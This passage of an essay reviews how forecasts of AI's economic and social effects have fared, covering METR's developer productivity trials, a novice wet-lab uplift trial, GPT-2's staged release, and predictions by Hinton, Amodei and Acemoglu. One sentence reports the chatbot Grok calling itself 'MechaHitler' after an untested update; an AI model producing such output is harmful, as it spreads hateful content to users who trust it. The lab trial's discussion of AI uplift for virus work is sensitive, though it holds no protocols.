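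The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he hasn't, both groups will get almost perfect Brier scores (0.0001 and 0.0081), and the result will be very weak evidence of which group understood AI better.

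## Predicting social and economic effects

Forecasting panels mostly predict AI's capabilities, and most of them have guessed too low, while people who predict its effects on jobs, productivity or security have often guessed too high. Both can be true because a lot has to happen between an AI completing a task in a test and anyone noticing a change in the world.

### From a capability to an effect

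Having to check a model's work limits how much time it saves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model finds the risky clauses in contracts about as well as a junior lawyer, missing something in one contract out of 20. Nobody knows which one, so a lawyer has to check them all. If checking takes 40% as long as reviewing from scratch, the firm saves at most 60% of the time, however fast the model is. This kind of unreliability is common outside tests. METR found that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified.

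The time saved also has to be worth more than the firm pays for the model and for its occasional expensive mistakes. People also have to use the model, and many use AI only a little. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, report that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but that people use it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even if AI doubled what people got done in those hours, total output would rise by only 0.5% to 3.5%.

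Larger gains usually require firms to reorganise their work. If reviewing contracts takes up a fifth of a lawyer's week, saving 60% of that time frees 12% of the week. The firm could employ fewer lawyers, take on more clients, or shorten working hours, and a forecaster can't tell which from the model's performance alone. If the law requires a licensed lawyer to sign every review, the firm will still need at least one.

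People also react to forecasts. If students choose other careers because they hear that AI will replace junior lawyers, firms may end up short of junior lawyers. Warnings can prevent the harm they describe. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If no such weapon appears, the fear may have been exaggerated, or the safeguards may have worked.

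### Will the change take decades?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that steps like these will make AI's effects slow. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the building of products that use it, and both from the slower process in which people and organisations adopt those products and adapt to them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't make the later stages equally fast. They expect transformative effects "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*).

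In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when developers create it, so governments and companies have many chances to intervene along the way. They think this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI.

The AI Futures Project replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. It cites the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Grok's developer took it down only briefly, and millions of people continued to trust it for facts.

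This argument seems right wherever one person or company can adopt AI without permission and competitors then have to keep up, as in programming. It is weaker for hospitals or courts, where even a bold user needs the agreement of a regulator, an insurer or a judge. A hospital can't pressure others to adopt AI faster by moving first if its licence depends on following the same rules as they do.

The two sides disagree mainly about self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself and become capable enough to make today's estimates of its limits irrelevant. If that happens, many of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe would shrink, since a very capable AI could make itself more reliable and help firms reorganise. Some delays would remain. For example, a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take that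 long unless regulators accepted a different kind of evidence.

Evidence from the early years can't settle whether AI is quite unlike earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that its effects may arrive gradually at first even if it is. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, predicted no AI-driven GDP growth by 2026, so its absence doesn't count against him.

The evidence so far fits a mixture of the two views. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and AI had spread faster than the personal computer did, although Bengio and colleagues put use below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The largest measured effects are inside AI companies, such as the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic. These companies build the models, decide whether to trust them, and reorganise their own work around them,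 so most of the usual delays are short. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect the pace elsewhere to depend on human and organisational change. They have founded a research organisation to study those bottlenecks and the prospects for self-improving AI.

### The release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI made one of the first public forecasts of harm from a language model when it announced GPT-2, which could continue a piece of writing for several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abuse. It therefore withheld the full version at first and published four versions over nine months, from 124 million parameters to the full 1.5 billion in November.

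OpenAI used the delay to look for misuse and to have outside researchers study the risks. A team at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. Stories from the full version averaged 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for stories from the version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. When it published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

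GPT-2's limited usefulness probably did more to prevent misuse than the staged release did. Two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of computing, and anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-2 could have used theirs. GPT-2 could write the kind of text that OpenAI feared, but not reliably. Its text often wandered off the subject, so a propagandist would have had to generate many samples and pick out the good ones, which would have saved little or no work over writing by hand.

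The harms on OpenAI's list did appear later, with better models. Bengio and colleagues describe scams, fraud and blackmail that use AI-generated content, and experiments in which AI was as effective as human writing at influencing people, but they say that systematic data on how common these harms are is still limited. OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse but wrong, or at least early, about which model would make them practical. It gave no date or rate of misuse, so one can't say how far off it was.

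### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports a much better test of a forecast. The study involved 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the programmers could use AI on each task. When allowed to use AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were then among the best models available.

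Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't make them look more productive just by producing more code. The researchers compared the time the tasks took and adjusted for how hard the programmers had expected each one to be. They also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and paid them more for accurate answers:

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Speed compared with no AI |
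|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64× |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61× |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 1.32× |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25× |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84× |

AI had slowed the programmers down, and they hadn't noticed. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they misjudged the effect of AI specifically, not time in general.

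Becker and colleagues looked at 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it didn't help. They already knew their projects extremely well. The projects were large, averaging more than a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. Several of these explanations wouldn't apply to someone starting a small new program, and the researchers warned against generalising to other settings or to later models.

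METR's estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, finds so much variation that the data are compatible with both large speed-ups and large slowdowns, and estimates the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%. But even the optimistic end of METR's interval, a 2% slowdown, is far from the 38% reduction in time that the experts expected.

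### Newer measurements

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to save returning programmers 18% of their time (95% confidence interval from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown) and new recruits 4% (from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown). The AI Futures Project took its uplift figures of 1.2 and 1.04 from these results.

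METR considers both figures unreliable because reluctance to work without AI affected who took part and which tasks they included. Some people refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants left out some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

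Leaving out tasks like these can change the estimated time saving a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that AI halves the time needed for the 40% of work that programmers withhold and saves 4% on the rest. The trial would measure a 4% saving, but the true saving would be 22% (0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 50%). Results from the submitted tasks are weak evidence of this effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help substantially.

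Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own estimates, and the first trial showed that people could be wrong even about whether AI was helping them. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers whose median answers implied that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, though METR gave reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

METR (2026) asked about value because AI changes which tasks people choose. With AI, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive data display that would have taken ten hours by hand. The researcher is ten times as fast on that task, but if the display is only worth an hour of their time, the gain in value is zero. The same problem affects estimates based on finished code. Epoch AI had three AI models judge how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce the changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between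 April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours, though nobody would probably have bothered to do some of that work by hand.

In METR's latest attempt to measure AI uplift, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud describe a pilot in which all participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. They randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

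This design gives nobody a reason to drop out or hide tasks. But it compares two AI systems, so it doesn't measure uplift over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.3 times as fast at this task (an invented figure), people with Fable 5 would be about 2.3 times as fast as people without AI. The task also has a single number as its goal, and AI does best at that kind of work.

The experts expected tools from the first half of 2025 to make programmers 1.6 times as fast. The newer results suggest that this forecast was too early but not unreasonable. By late 2026, a speedup of that size is plausible for many tasks and may be an underestimate, though nobody has measured it reliably.

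### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biologists have run a similar trial on whether AI helps untrained people do the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

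While the trial was running, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
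| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Parry and colleagues conclude that the superforecasters did best and the virologists worst. This is true for the success rates themselves, because the virologists greatly overestimated what beginners can do. But the virologists were closer on how much AI adds, which is the policy question. Their median forecast with AI was 1.3 times their median without it, while the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate. With only 17 virologists and one trial, neither ranking is strong evidence of which group forecasts better.

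The result depends on just nine people who succeeded, four with AI and five without it. Three more successes in the AI group would have raised its success rate from 5.2% to 9.1%. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They had planned for far higher success rates than they got.

Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and producing the virus (18% against 12%), but slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%). Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large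 effect unlikely but is compatible with a moderate one or none.

The models in the trial did very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but beginners may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Two fifths of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture of their work for it to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put into words.

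How far the trial's results apply to later models depends on why people failed. In the DNA task, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could fix those errors even if users stayed the same, but a model that knows more biology won't necessarily help someone who is clumsy at the bench. Beginners are also getting better at using AI. The trial is therefore decent evidence that AI helps less in a laboratory than written tests suggest, but poor evidence of how much the models of late 2026 would help.

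Forecasters seem to have taken it as stronger evidence than that. After seeing the result, they gave a median prediction for the AI group of 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Their earlier predictions had been far too high, and a few months later they expected hardly any improvement in a year. They might have overcorrected. Forecasters have often underestimated progress in the models themselves, so 11% in 2030 looks low.

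### Radiologists, office juniors and the economy

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that within five years AI would read medical images better than they do, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025, American hospitals were short of radiologists and offered a record number of training places. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

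Even if AI had read images perfectly by 2021, it might not have reduced the number of radiologists. A study of three hospitals in Vancouver found that radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many patients (1/0.64). Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand for scans grew by less than 56%, and cheaper, faster scans tend to increase demand. Hospitals would also need regulators and insurers to accept a diagnosis that no doctor had checked. Hinton's forecast about jobs did not account for these factors.

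In his best-known warning about jobs, in May 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Todd found that AI had not greatly affected employment by October 2026, which rules out the earliest date in that range, but the forecast remains open until May 2030.

The two parts of Amodei's warning also differ quite a lot in size. American unemployment was about 4% when he spoke, so reaching 10% would require another 6% of the workforce to lose their jobs and not find others. Losing half of entry-level office jobs could cause that rise by itself only if those jobs made up 12% of all employment. To raise unemployment to 20%, they would have to make up 32%. AI would have to replace many experienced workers too, or cause a recession.

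Total unemployment is therefore a poor early test of the first part, and data on young workers are better. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The decline began in late 2022, when ChatGPT was released, but higher interest rates were also leading technology companies to cut back at that time, so AI may not be the whole cause. A decline like this is what one would expect to see first if Amodei is right, though it is much smaller than the one he predicted.

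Economists' forecasts range widely because they fill in the steps from capability to effect with different numbers. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's contribution to productivity over ten years roughly as follows:

1. AI could affect tasks that account for about 20% of work.
2. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within the decade, which makes 4.6% of work.
3. AI would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%.
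4. The gain in productivity is 4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66% over the whole decade.

Goldman Sachs had estimated a year earlier that AI could raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu didn't measure exactly the same thing, but their estimates differ mostly because they made different assumptions about how much work AI would take over. Acemoglu based the share of work AI could affect on what language models could do in 2023, and he took the share of that work for which firms would find AI profitable, 23%, from a study of computer vision. If those shares were 40% and 80%, the same calculation would give 4.6%. Updating it for the abilities of today's models, with everything else unchanged, would give a much higher number than Acemoglu's.

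Current data can't show which of these forecasts is right. Acemoglu's forecast amounts to less than 0.07% a year, which is far too small to see in national statistics. Goldman Sachs counted its ten years from widespread adoption, which arguably hasn't happened yet. Todd observed that AI had not greatly affected GDP by October 2026, but this is evidence only against forecasts of a rapid economic transformation by then.

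### Do trend lines work outside technology?

On 1 December, Cleo Nardo (2026) argued in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters who have done well so far are about to lose their advantage. In Nardo's view, they succeeded by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously when the results sounded like science fiction, which worked because the future of AI depended mainly on technology. Nardo thinks it will now depend more on politics, international relations, the economy and culture, where such lines either don't exist or give wrong predictions.

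Nardo's main evidence is that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts were good, while his forecasts about propaganda, censorship and a divided internet were mostly wrong. In another example, the *AI 2027* scenario had China centralising its AI companies and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo also points out that *AI 2027* leaves more possibilities open than "What 2026 Looks Like", although a team spent months on it and it looks ahead only two years instead of five. Nardo thinks this is because social events now matter more and are harder to predict.

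The last point is weak. Kokotajlo wrote the earlier essay as a single best guess, but that doesn't mean he was more certain. His own explanation, that the later scenario covers more technical changes, is reason enough for more caution.

The classification of Kokotajlo's successes is also doubtful. One forecast Nardo lists as right and "mostly technical" is that by 2023 AI would earn enough to pay for training runs of more than $100 million, but this is about customers and investors. Another is that companies would shape what chatbots say about their feelings, which is at least partly about culture. If these count as social forecasts, the contrast is less sharp.

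Economic forecasts that were too low are a bigger problem for Nardo's argument. Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue as badly as they underestimated test scores, and extrapolating the trend would have helped. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.75-fold in 2025, and another year at that rate would give about $144 billion at the end of 2026. The superforecasters' figure for OpenAI and Anthropic was already too low by July. Forecasters also underestimated spending on the largest training runs, which is an investment decision.

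So the economy only partly belongs on Nardo's list of things that trend lines can't predict. Revenue and spending on computing have grown along fairly regular curves, perhaps because each sale or investment needs only a buyer and a seller to agree. Employment, productivity and law depend on many more people, some of whom will resist, and in the cases above, forecasts about them were too high or too early. Public concern about technology also rose much less than forecasters expected.

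Nardo is right that nobody can predict by extending a line on a graph whether job losses will cause a populist backlash, or who will most influence President Trump's views of AI. But political forecasters have other methods. Superforecasters earned their reputation on political questions, in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They looked at how often similar events had happened before, revised their estimates frequently and averaged them, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. They could use the same methods today to forecast whether the United States and China will sign an agreement on AI by the end of 2027. It would be much harder for them to forecast whether voters would blame AI companies, the government or foreign rivals if AI caused mass unemployment, because that has never happened.
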